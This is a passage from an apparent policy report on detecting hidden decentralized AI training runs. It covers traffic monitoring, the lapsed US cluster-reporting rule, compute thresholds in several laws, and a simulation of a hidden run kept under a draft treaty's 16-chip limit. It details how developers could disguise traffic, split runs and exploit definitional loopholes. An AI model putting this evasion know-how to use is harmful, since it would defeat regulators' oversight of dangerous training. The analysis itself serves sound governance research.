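Seferis and Fist are the most optimistic about detection. They argue that even if a developer reduces communication a thousandfold, training a frontier model still produces a lot of traffic, and that exchanges after a fixed number of steps form a recognisable pattern. They also point out that a conventional training run has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a job that looks like training and regularly sends data elsewhere is suspicious even if the volume is modest.

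Kryś and colleagues say that the volume of data and the addresses at the other end might reveal jobs running in parallel. But they think a developer could probably mask the pattern, and note that INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated only once every 38 minutes even though nobody was trying to hide them. Rahman also expects that a developer could disguise the traffic without slowing the training. Rahman therefore rates traffic monitoring very low and thinks evaders have the advantage, but calls for more research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate the use of trained models, goes further, describing the computing and bandwidth of each node in a distributed run as indistinguishable from non-AI work.

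The two sides disagree partly because they have different observers in mind. Seferis and Fist are writing about a cloud company, which can classify a job as training before it looks at the traffic. An internet provider can't do that, so it can't tell whether a transfer comes from a training run, a backup or a film studio. Seferis and Fist may well be right about cloud companies, and Rahman about internet providers.

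The two documented runs give each side some support. Covenant-72B exchanged data every 21 minutes and INTELLECT-1 about every 45, or 68 and 32 times a day, which should be plenty for software to notice a repeating pattern. But ordinary network congestion made the length of INTELLECT-1's exchanges vary by several minutes, so a detector would have to tolerate a lot of irregularity, which would make it more likely to flag innocent traffic.

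The volumes also only partly fit Rahman's view. Using a simulator, Rahman estimates that a node in a run above 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second. Covenant-72B used far less computing, but its average download rate was about six times as high. The difference probably depends on whether each node downloads every update or only the average of the updates.

Even so, detection is getting harder. Covenant-72B's nodes uploaded about a ninth as much per exchange as INTELLECT-1's, though the model is seven times the size. Sarfi and colleagues found that this kind of compression need not make the model worse. They trained 512-million-parameter models on eight nodes that synchronised every 15 steps. Sending about 3% of the numbers in each update gave a prediction error of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent all of them. Sending less than 1% raised the error to 2.79.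 In a different test, sending the update in three parts cut peak traffic to a third without changing total traffic or model quality.

Disguising network traffic also appears to add less overhead than disguising power draw. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested against a power meter required up to 267% more computation. If Rahman is right, hiding traffic would require no extra computation, since nodes spend most of their time computing and have some freedom about when to communicate. Nobody has measured this overhead, however, and it could be higher for a node whose connection is already nearly full.

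### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test these claims by recording the encrypted traffic of several real low-communication runs and mixing it with records from many ordinary business connections. The people building the detector would not know which connections belonged to the runs. A separate team would then study the detector and try to disguise its own traffic, because a detector can do much worse against someone trying to hide. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute power recordings.

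The experiment should report results separately for a single internet provider, for several providers that share their records, and for a storage or cloud company. It should also measure how much each disguise slows training or harms the model. If the detector still found most of the nodes at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, Rahman's rating would be too pessimistic. If it worked only for the storage or cloud company, regulators would know not to spend money monitoring the wider internet.

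Researchers would need about 3 million daily records from innocent connections, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million. A provider with 100,000 business customers would collect that many in a month, although records from the same customer on different days are not fully independent. Obtaining the records may be harder than analysing them, because they show whom each customer communicates with.

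No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest tests, by Kimpson and colleagues and by Rahman and Tajdari, used power draw and chip readings instead. Seferis and Fist, Kryś and colleagues, and Rahman all reason about network traffic from how the training methods work. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI could start by asking participants in their next runs to record their own traffic.

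## The US cluster-reporting rule and the laws that count training compute

A regulator has less searching to do if the law requires chip owners and model developers to report. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the US government, and required companies to report on the most powerful models they were developing. A developer who split a run across sites could avoid the cluster requirement. The model requirement would still apply, but the government would have fewer ways to notice a developer who ignored it. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that cover models but not clusters.

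### The order and the proposed rule

The order told the Commerce Department to define which clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the text in the Federal Register (2023) set three conditions:

- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected" by "data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines links them.
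- Together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Anyone with such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, kept the 10^20 figure and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. Its reporting duty for models applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were.

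Companies would have reported every quarter on what they planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The rule would have covered American companies' foreign branches, so a company could not have avoided it by training overseas. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

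The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Officials can use it to issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Wilfully refusing to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but a regulator trying to connect one site to a larger training run would need to inspect the building and question its staff under oath, and the Act allows both.

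### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), gives the threshold as 100 exaflops, an exaflop being 10^18 operations per second. At an H100's 16-bit speed, that equals

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

But neither text specified 16-bit arithmetic. At the chip's 8-bit speed, the threshold falls to about 50,500 H100s, or about 25,000 if the owner also counts sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised speed. The bureau's proposal ruled out sparsity but left the number of bits open, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster was either above or below the threshold.

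Whichever figure is right, the cluster threshold was much higher than the computing speed a 10^26-operation run requires. At the 8-bit speeds assumed earlier, 14,600 H100s can complete that run in 100 days, and their combined theoretical maximum is less than a third of 10^20 operations per second. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model in one building without having a reportable cluster. The gap was far wider for biological models, since about 15 H100s can reach their reporting threshold of 10^23 operations in 100 days.

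A site with 50,000 to 100,000 H100s also draws roughly 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for satellite analysts to find it. Most of the sites reported under the cluster rule would therefore have been ones the government could already see, though it would still have benefited from learning who owned each one and how much computing power it had.

### Three ways to arrange 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s. At 8-bit speed, the chips have twice the rule's threshold for computing power, so whether the company must report them as a cluster depends on where they are and how they are connected.

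| Layout | Reportable under the 2023 order? | Reportable under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | Yes, if the campus counts as "a single datacenter" | Yes |
| Twenty linked data centres of 5,000 chips | No, because they are not in "a single datacenter" | Perhaps, if the links exceed 300 Gbit/s |
| 6,250 nodes of 16 chips on ordinary internet lines | No, because they are not in "a single datacenter" | No, because the links are too slow |

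A campus often has several buildings, and because the order did not define "datacenter", the company could have argued that each building was a separate datacenter. The proposal removed that argument if fast links joined the buildings.

The twenty data centres would count as a cluster under the proposal only if their links were fast enough and "data center networking" covered links between sites. Google's four-region run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a hundredth of the proposed minimum, so twenty sites connected at those speeds would not form a cluster. Some companies build much faster lines between their data centres, but a lawyer could still argue that "data center networking" means the network inside a building. The bureau's summary of the threshold refers only to "networking", which suggests a broader meaning, but the draft regulation includes the words "data center".

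The small nodes clearly fall outside the proposed rule. Its minimum link speed is more than 800 times what an INTELLECT-1 node used during exchanges with other nodes. The links between chips inside each node may be fast enough, but 16 H100s have only about 0.03% of the required computing power.

When large training runs needed fast connections, the link-speed condition separated training clusters from a company's scattered web servers. Low-communication training can use slow links, so link speed no longer reliably distinguishes the two. The bureau could have dropped the condition and counted all the chips that one company controls. That would have caught all three layouts, but not a run divided among companies with hidden common ownership. The November 2026 export rule partly does this by counting "linked data centers" together. MIRI's draft treaty would instead lower the size limit to 16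 H100-equivalents.

Splitting a run mattered even more for the order's third reporting duty, the basis for the unfinished rule on cloud companies' foreign customers. Until the Commerce Department chose its own test, a customer's model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre. If a foreign customer had split a run several times that size across twenty rented data centres, the cloud company would not have had to report it.

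### What happened to the proposal

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A note to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names Executive Order 14179 instead, but that order came three days later, and it required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

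The bureau does not appear to have finalised the rule. A copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) made before the revocation lists it as not finalised. A February 2026 copy of FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* still shows the 2024 proposal as the only document in the file.

Some reporting did take place through a mandatory survey that the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing powerful models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that governments can administer reporting based on compute, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. The survey supports only the claim that governments can administer such reporting, because the bureau already knew which companies to ask.

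A future administration could revive the scheme fairly quickly. The Defense Production Act does not depend on the revoked order, and in its proposal, the bureau cited a separate 2012 order as the source of its powers under the Act.

### Laws that count operations wherever they happen

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP. As Rahman summarises it, the law requires transparency and incident reports and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

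| Law | Threshold | What the developer must tell officials | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That the model has reached the threshold, within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
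| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws sets conditions on where the chips are or how they are connected. If the company with 100,000 H100s trained one model for 100 days, it would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. That exceeds all three thresholds whether the chips are on one campus or in 6,250 garages. If a community of volunteers trained a model, it may be unclear who must file the report, but the training compute is counted the same way.

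Splitting a run can bring a model over the threshold, because the laws count operations regardless of how good the resulting model is. According to Epoch AI's extrapolation, a run across 100 sites needs about 2.5 times as much computation as a centralised one. A developer who wanted to match the model from a centralised run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore need 10^26 FLOP and would reach California's threshold.

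Splitting a run changes how it looks to an inspector who finds only part of it. One of the twenty data centres would perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is enough to raise questions under the EU law, but an inspector applying California's threshold might conclude that the site was well within the limit. A node of 16 chips would perform about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of even the EU threshold.

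### How developers estimate the total, and who checks it

The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 let developers calculate training compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. The second is to estimate six operations per model parameter per training token. Developers must make the estimate before the main training run begins and believe it is accurate to within 30%. A run estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up above the threshold.

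An auditor could use both calculations to look for undeclared sites. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reported a model like that but declared only 1,460 H100s running for 100 days, the declared chips could account for about 10^25 FLOP, and nearly three-quarters of the computation must have happened somewhere else. This works only if the developer reports the token count honestly, because an auditor can determine the number of parameters from the finished model but not the amount of text used to train it.

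The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, using its source code if necessary. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when the developer has failed to report it. California has no comparable process. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a model's training compute or undergo an outside audit. The state relies on published documents, incident reports and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. Its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a little-known group with less revenue would not face them even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. For a large company, a $1 million fine is about the price of 33 H100s.

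*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect runs that developers do not report. The H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, and regulators could adapt these to check developers who cooperate. The counters are weak evidence against anyone else, because manufacturers designed them for debugging software and their readings pass through software that an owner might alter. An auditor would also need readings from every site, including any the developer had not disclosed.

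The EU law gives regulators another chance to discover an unreported training run because it covers models that developers place on the European market. Selling a model there reveals that it exists, and regulators would have reason to question a company that sells a very capable model but has reported nothing. A group that trained a model for its own secret use would not be discovered this way.

### Federal and Chinese rules in late 2026

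No federal rule in force appears to require American developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead requires three agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott. The framework for developers is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval.

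Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state rules for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

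House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any since. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without setting its own training-compute threshold, only the EU's would remain of the three.

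China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties do not depend on training compute, and China does not seem to have a reporting threshold like the American or European ones. Chinese officials may well learn about large runs in other ways, but a foreign government could not rely on China's published rules to learn about them.

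### Whether compute thresholds were failing anyway

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that thresholds had deeper problems than split runs. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, they miss models that achieve more with less computing. Ball's example was GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters but whose original version was matched on important tests within 18 months by models with 8 billion.

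Ball also pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which do better when they use more computation on each answer. That computation happens after training, so it does not count towards a training threshold. Ball thought SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would not have covered either of the first two o1 models, although it was meant to regulate the next generation of models.

Later estimates support this. Epoch AI, whose figures Rahman cites, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If these estimates are right, GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 but still below the 10^26 threshold that Biden's order had set two years before its release. Both models would have exceeded the EU threshold.

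SB 1047 tried to account for falling prices by also requiring that training cost more than $100 million. At the speeds assumed here, a 10^26 FLOP run uses about 35 million H100-hours, which would cost $70 million at $2 an hour. The bill would therefore have applied only from about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that threshold would have risen as prices fell. This protects small companies but makes the problem of efficient models worse.

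Ball thinks split runs add to these difficulties because an evader can use a per-facility threshold to work out how small to make the pieces. Three or four pieces might be enough. Ball was not sure that split training would work across data centres with different owners or different chips. Google has since mixed older and newer chips in one run, and Covenant-72B's participants supplied their own hardware, which partly resolves that doubt.

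A capability test, like the one in the June 2026 order, avoids the problem of efficient models and works the same however a developer arranged the training. But officials can run it only after the developer has trained a model and handed it over. A compute threshold can apply while the developer is still planning, and it gives an inspector something to compare with chip purchases and electricity bills. That makes compute the more useful measure for finding a hidden run, even if it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be.

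Ball accepted that thresholds could serve the narrower purpose of getting a few leading companies to talk to the government, and was not very worried that those companies would hide their runs. In comments to Transformer, Heim and Pilz similarly argued that a government can follow the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies able to supply a frontier run, however many buildings the chips end up in. They also expected the cables between sites to require large, visible construction projects. That expectation now looks wrong, since Google's four-region run needed only the kind of connection that data centres already have.

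The rest of their argument is stronger for California's threshold than for the EU's. The chips for a 10^26 run over 100 days cost about $440 million at $30,000 each, and few organisations could spend that much without investors, suppliers and hundreds of employees knowing. The chips for a 10^25 run cost about $44 million, which many companies that no AI regulator has contacted could afford. Self-reporting probably works well enough for the known developers, who have a lot to lose from a false report and many people who could expose one. It doesn't help find a developer who has decided not to report, and the threat of a fine deters that developer only if chip records, an employee or the model itself might reveal the run.

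## A simulated hidden run under a draft treaty's 16-chip limit

A treaty that bans large training runs has to deal with developers who report nothing. MIRI's 2025 draft would require governments to register any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a limit thousands of times lower than the one in President Biden's order. Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every node within that limit and connects the nodes over the internet. In the simulation, two nodes are enough to exceed the treaty's cap on training compute. Matching a single-site run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 75,000 chips.

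### What the treaty would allow

A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty. The rules for a training run depend on its total number of operations:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
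| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

A separate ban covers further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them substantially.

The drafters set the main cap slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that they attribute to DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models under the cap to be harmless with the training methods of that time, and wanted a margin in case methods improved. A run slightly over the cap would therefore break the treaty but might not produce a dangerous model. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and a technical body could change them.

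Governments would have 120 days to find every covered chip cluster and move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them or uses them for banned training.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the caps on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of one unregistered set could easily do small runs but would struggle to reach the banned scale. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The drafters considered 8 chips as a possible later limit, but they already expect sets of 16 to be hard to find.

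### What counts as a covered chip cluster

A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet at least one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

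The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no buildings other than data centres have connections that fast, and developers generally considered slower ones impractical for training. Low-communication training has weakened that reasoning. But the condition about shared workloads has no minimum speed, so it also covers distributed runs. If 34 nodes of 16 H100-equivalents train one model together, they legally form a single cluster of 544, all of which the owner must declare.

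This is hard to prove. An inspector who finds one node sees 16 chips, exactly the permitted number. Inspectors can check the first two conditions by counting chips and examining cables, but the third depends on what the chips are doing with chips elsewhere. MIRI acknowledges that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". The treaty already banned the run Rahman simulated, so the simulation tests whether anyone could enforce that ban.

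### The assumptions

Rahman's simulator takes results from published experiments with distributed training and extrapolates them to larger networks. For a given amount of training compute, it looks for the cheapest combination of nodes. The main results rest on these assumptions:

- Each node has an internet connection of 100 megabits per second.
- Each node stays within 16 H100-equivalents. It may contain 16 H100s, 50 older A100s, or 16 GH200s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have 144 gigabytes of memory each instead of 80.
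- The nodes compress their updates 150-fold. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression and raised the figure after Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold.
- Training lasts 740 days, or about two years.

The 740 days come from a model by Epoch AI of how long a training run can sensibly last. A developer who waits can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and may still finish first. The longest sensible run is

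T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At current rates, chips improve 1.37-fold a year for the same money, software threefold, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. The sum is 2.67, so T is about four and a half months.

Rahman assumes the treaty would slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The sum falls to 0.49, which gives the two years. In this respect, a treaty that works well gives a hidden run more time. More than half of the fall comes from slower growth in spending, and about a third from slower progress in software. If chips and spending slowed as assumed but software still improved threefold a year, T would be only about ten months, and the developer would need more than twice as many chips to do the same training.

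### From chips to useful training

The simulator first calculates how large a single-site run would have the same effect as the distributed one:

C_local = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time × η.

Here η is the efficiency of the network, the fraction of its work that isn't lost because the chips are apart. It combines several factors:

- **Time between synchronisations.** The copies of the model drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them works less well if they wait longer.
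- **Number of copies.** Each additional copy contributes less than the one before. This loss becomes severe in large networks.
- **Compression of updates.** Discarding most of an update loses some information, though experiments suggest that the loss can be very small.
- **Splitting the model.** If a model is too large for one node, several nodes hold parts of it and send each other compressed intermediate results. Each boundary between parts causes a further loss. This factor doesn't apply when every node holds a complete copy.

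A second formula adjusts for the size of the model:

C_quality = χ × C_local.

The factor χ reflects the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. A node with little memory can hold only a small model. The developer can keep training it on more text, but it improves less than a larger model would with the same computation. C_quality is the computation that a well-balanced run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

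### Three sizes of run

These are the simulation's results for three targets. The last column shows how many H100s would do the same amount of training at one site in the same 740 days.

| Target (C_local) | Nodes | Chips | Hardware cost | Useful share of the chips' capacity | Quality-adjusted compute | Chips needed at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | At least 62% | About 10^24 | 20 |
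| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 198 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 4,700 | About 75,000 | $3.8 billion | About 3% | About 2 × 10^25 | 1,980 |

The useful shares in the first and last rows follow from the chip counts, assuming H100s that run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. One node of 16 H100s performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 740 days, just under the treaty's cap. Two nodes exceed the cap unless they waste more than 38% of their work. A model of the best size for 10^24 FLOP, about 80 billion parameters, fits on one node, so the quality adjustment should be small.

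The middle row is easy to check by hand:

1. Thirty-four nodes of 16 GH200s make 544 chips.
2. At 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second each, their combined peak speed is 1.08 × 10^18.
3. At 40% of that speed for 740 days, or 6.4 × 10^7 seconds, they perform 2.75 × 10^25 operations.
4. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 1.02 × 10^25, the single-site equivalent.
5. Multiplying by a χ of 0.625 gives 6.4 × 10^24, the quality-adjusted figure.

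The developer buys 2.7 times as many chips as the 198 a single site would need, which fits Rahman's estimate that distributing this run about triples its cost. At the simulator's price of $28,000 each, the chips account for $15 million of the $31 million. The rest presumably pays for servers and other equipment. Buildings and staff would cost extra.

Step 5 adjusts for quality because each node can hold a model of only 160 billion parameters. The 2.75 × 10^25 operations would train such a model on about 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter, which is seven times the simulator's ideal ratio. A single site with enough memory could produce an equally good model with about 127 chips. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. Even after the adjustment, the hidden run's compute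 would be about twice that used to train DeepSeek-V3 and six times the treaty's cap.

Hardware costs rise much faster than the amount of training. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies them by more than 120. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $441 million. This is encouraging for treaty verifiers because the runs that matter most are also the hardest to hide. But it does little to protect the cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could exceed for a small fraction of that $441 million.

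### Operations that count in law

Rahman puts the cost of violating the EU's AI Act at $31 million and that of violating California's SB 53 at $3.8 billion. Both figures are for matching a single-site run of the threshold size, but wasted operations also count towards the legal thresholds. At 8 × 10^23 FLOP per node, 13 nodes would pass the EU threshold within two years for roughly $10 million, and about 124 would pass California's for around $100 million. Passing either threshold is legal if the developer meets the duties that come with it.

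The same reasoning applies to the treaty. The 34-node network would reach 10^24 operations after about 27 days and be in violation for the remaining 713. Inspectors would probably have to find it early to prevent a harmful model, but they would have almost two years to collect evidence of a breach.

### Would the hidden model match the frontier?

Rahman concludes that developers could train models as capable as current frontier models on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The simulation's largest run used a quality-adjusted 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo. But the largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times as much as the simulated run.

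But not all recent models need that much computation. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used considerably less, and notes that the total includes the training that follows the initial stage on raw text. The hidden run would use a fifth as much compute as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would be smaller for models that used less.

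The strongest models may need more. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that backslashN's "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov also guesses that methods which became available in 2026 could achieve the same result with about a third of the computation. That would still be about 10^26 FLOP, five times the hidden run's quality-adjusted total.

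Better methods also mean that a run with GPT-4's compute could produce a stronger model than GPT-4. If software efficiency triples every year, the same amount of compute is 27 times as effective after three years. But a hidden developer would benefit only if it knew the methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

Another problem with judging capability from C_quality is that the simulator derives it from loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss after the initial stage doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A distributed model with a good loss might also respond less well to that later training. In a small experiment with the open-source model nanochat, DiLoCo gave a competitive loss but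 lower scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming after the later stages. Switching to conventional training for those stages did not restore the scores. It is unclear whether large models would have the same problem.

So Rahman's claim looks too strong for the best models of late 2026, though it may be true of some less capable models released that year if the developer knows how to train them. The time needed also matters, because Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger by the time a two-year run finished. The hidden model could stay close to the frontier only if the treaty slowed other developers.

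The hidden network of 75,000 chips would take about two years to do the equivalent of one GPT-4-scale training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 every month. The network's owner could hardly recover from a failed attempt, whereas an ordinary company can experiment and start again.

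backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, which seems to be the crux. If they require 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a single site, the simulation suggests that a network of small nodes is a very poor way to obtain them, but 544 chips would be enough if they require only 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

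### How many chips inspectors could afford to miss

The number of chips missing from official records indicates how realistic these networks are. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The 10^25 run would need 544 chips, which is less than 0.1% of that total and equal to two or three of the orders that one Chinese dealer described to a reporter. The larger run would need 75,000 chips, about 11% of the median estimate, or 26% if the true total is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% range.

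If the smuggled chips were the only hidden ones and a treaty led governments to find 99% of them, the remaining 6,600 would be less than a tenth of what the 10^26 run needs, but enough for twelve networks of 544 chips. Governments would have to find more than 99.9% of the chips to rule out even one such network this way, but only about 89% to rule out the 10^26 run. The comparison is most relevant to a government that deliberately withholds some chips.

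### Hiding costs efficiency

A developer can make a network less conspicuous by using slower connections, but must then buy more hardware. Rahman calculated the cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP at several connection speeds:

| Connection | Nodes | Chips in each node | Steps between synchronisations | Useful share of capacity | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 16 GH200s | 4 | 0.4% | $2.8 billion |
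| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 50 A100s | 61 | 15% | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 16 GH200s | 19 | 37% | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 16 H100s | 7 | 54% | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 16 | 16 H100s | 2 | 82% | $13 million |

At 30 megabits per second, the nodes have to train alone for longer, so their copies of the model drift further apart, and the hardware costs almost four times as much as at 100 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the cheapest setup splits each copy between two nodes. Together, the nodes could perform about 250 times the target computation, so they must spend most of their time waiting for data.

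Network latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel. Placing nodes on different continents would therefore do little to slow the run if their connections were equally fast. Splitting a run among several countries could make it harder to investigate while barely reducing its efficiency.

Part of the savings with the faster connections comes from training a weaker model. At 300 megabits per second, each node's H100s can hold only 91 billion parameters, and the quality-adjusted compute falls to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

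Governments are unlikely to force developers onto slow connections. A business that can pay for 16 AI chips can easily pay for fast internet, and Rahman thinks that capping everyone's speed would be politically unacceptable. But a developer who reduces traffic to avoid notice faces much the same penalty as one with a slow connection. A developer who fears detection could therefore end up buying more chips, even if inspectors can't recognise training traffic.

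The developer would also have to trade the run's duration against its size. Finishing in six months instead of two years would require about four times as many chips if efficiency stayed the same, and more than that because efficiency would fall as the developer added nodes. A two-year run needs fewer purchases and sites but gives inspectors and informants four times as long to discover it.

### How far the results extend beyond the experiments

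The simulator's efficiency factors come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. Rahman extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Of the two larger results, the one for 10^25 FLOP is more reliable because it needs only about twice as many copies as the experiments, although the model is ten times as big. The 10^26 FLOP result goes far beyond anything engineers have tried. Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind that Rahman found, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

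Covenant-72B is still a useful test of the simulator because its results appeared after Rahman first built it. The model matched the older Llama 2 70B after training on much less text, and its developers report that the training run spent nearly all its time computing. These results support the simulator at 72 billion parameters but provide little evidence about runs with thousands of nodes.

The efficiency of splitting a model among nodes is especially uncertain. If the model is split into eight parts, compressing the intermediate results would alone reduce efficiency to 56% under pessimistic assumptions, equivalent to losing about 8% at each of the seven boundaries. At 2,000 nodes, those assumptions put the quality-adjusted compute 49% below Rahman's best guess.

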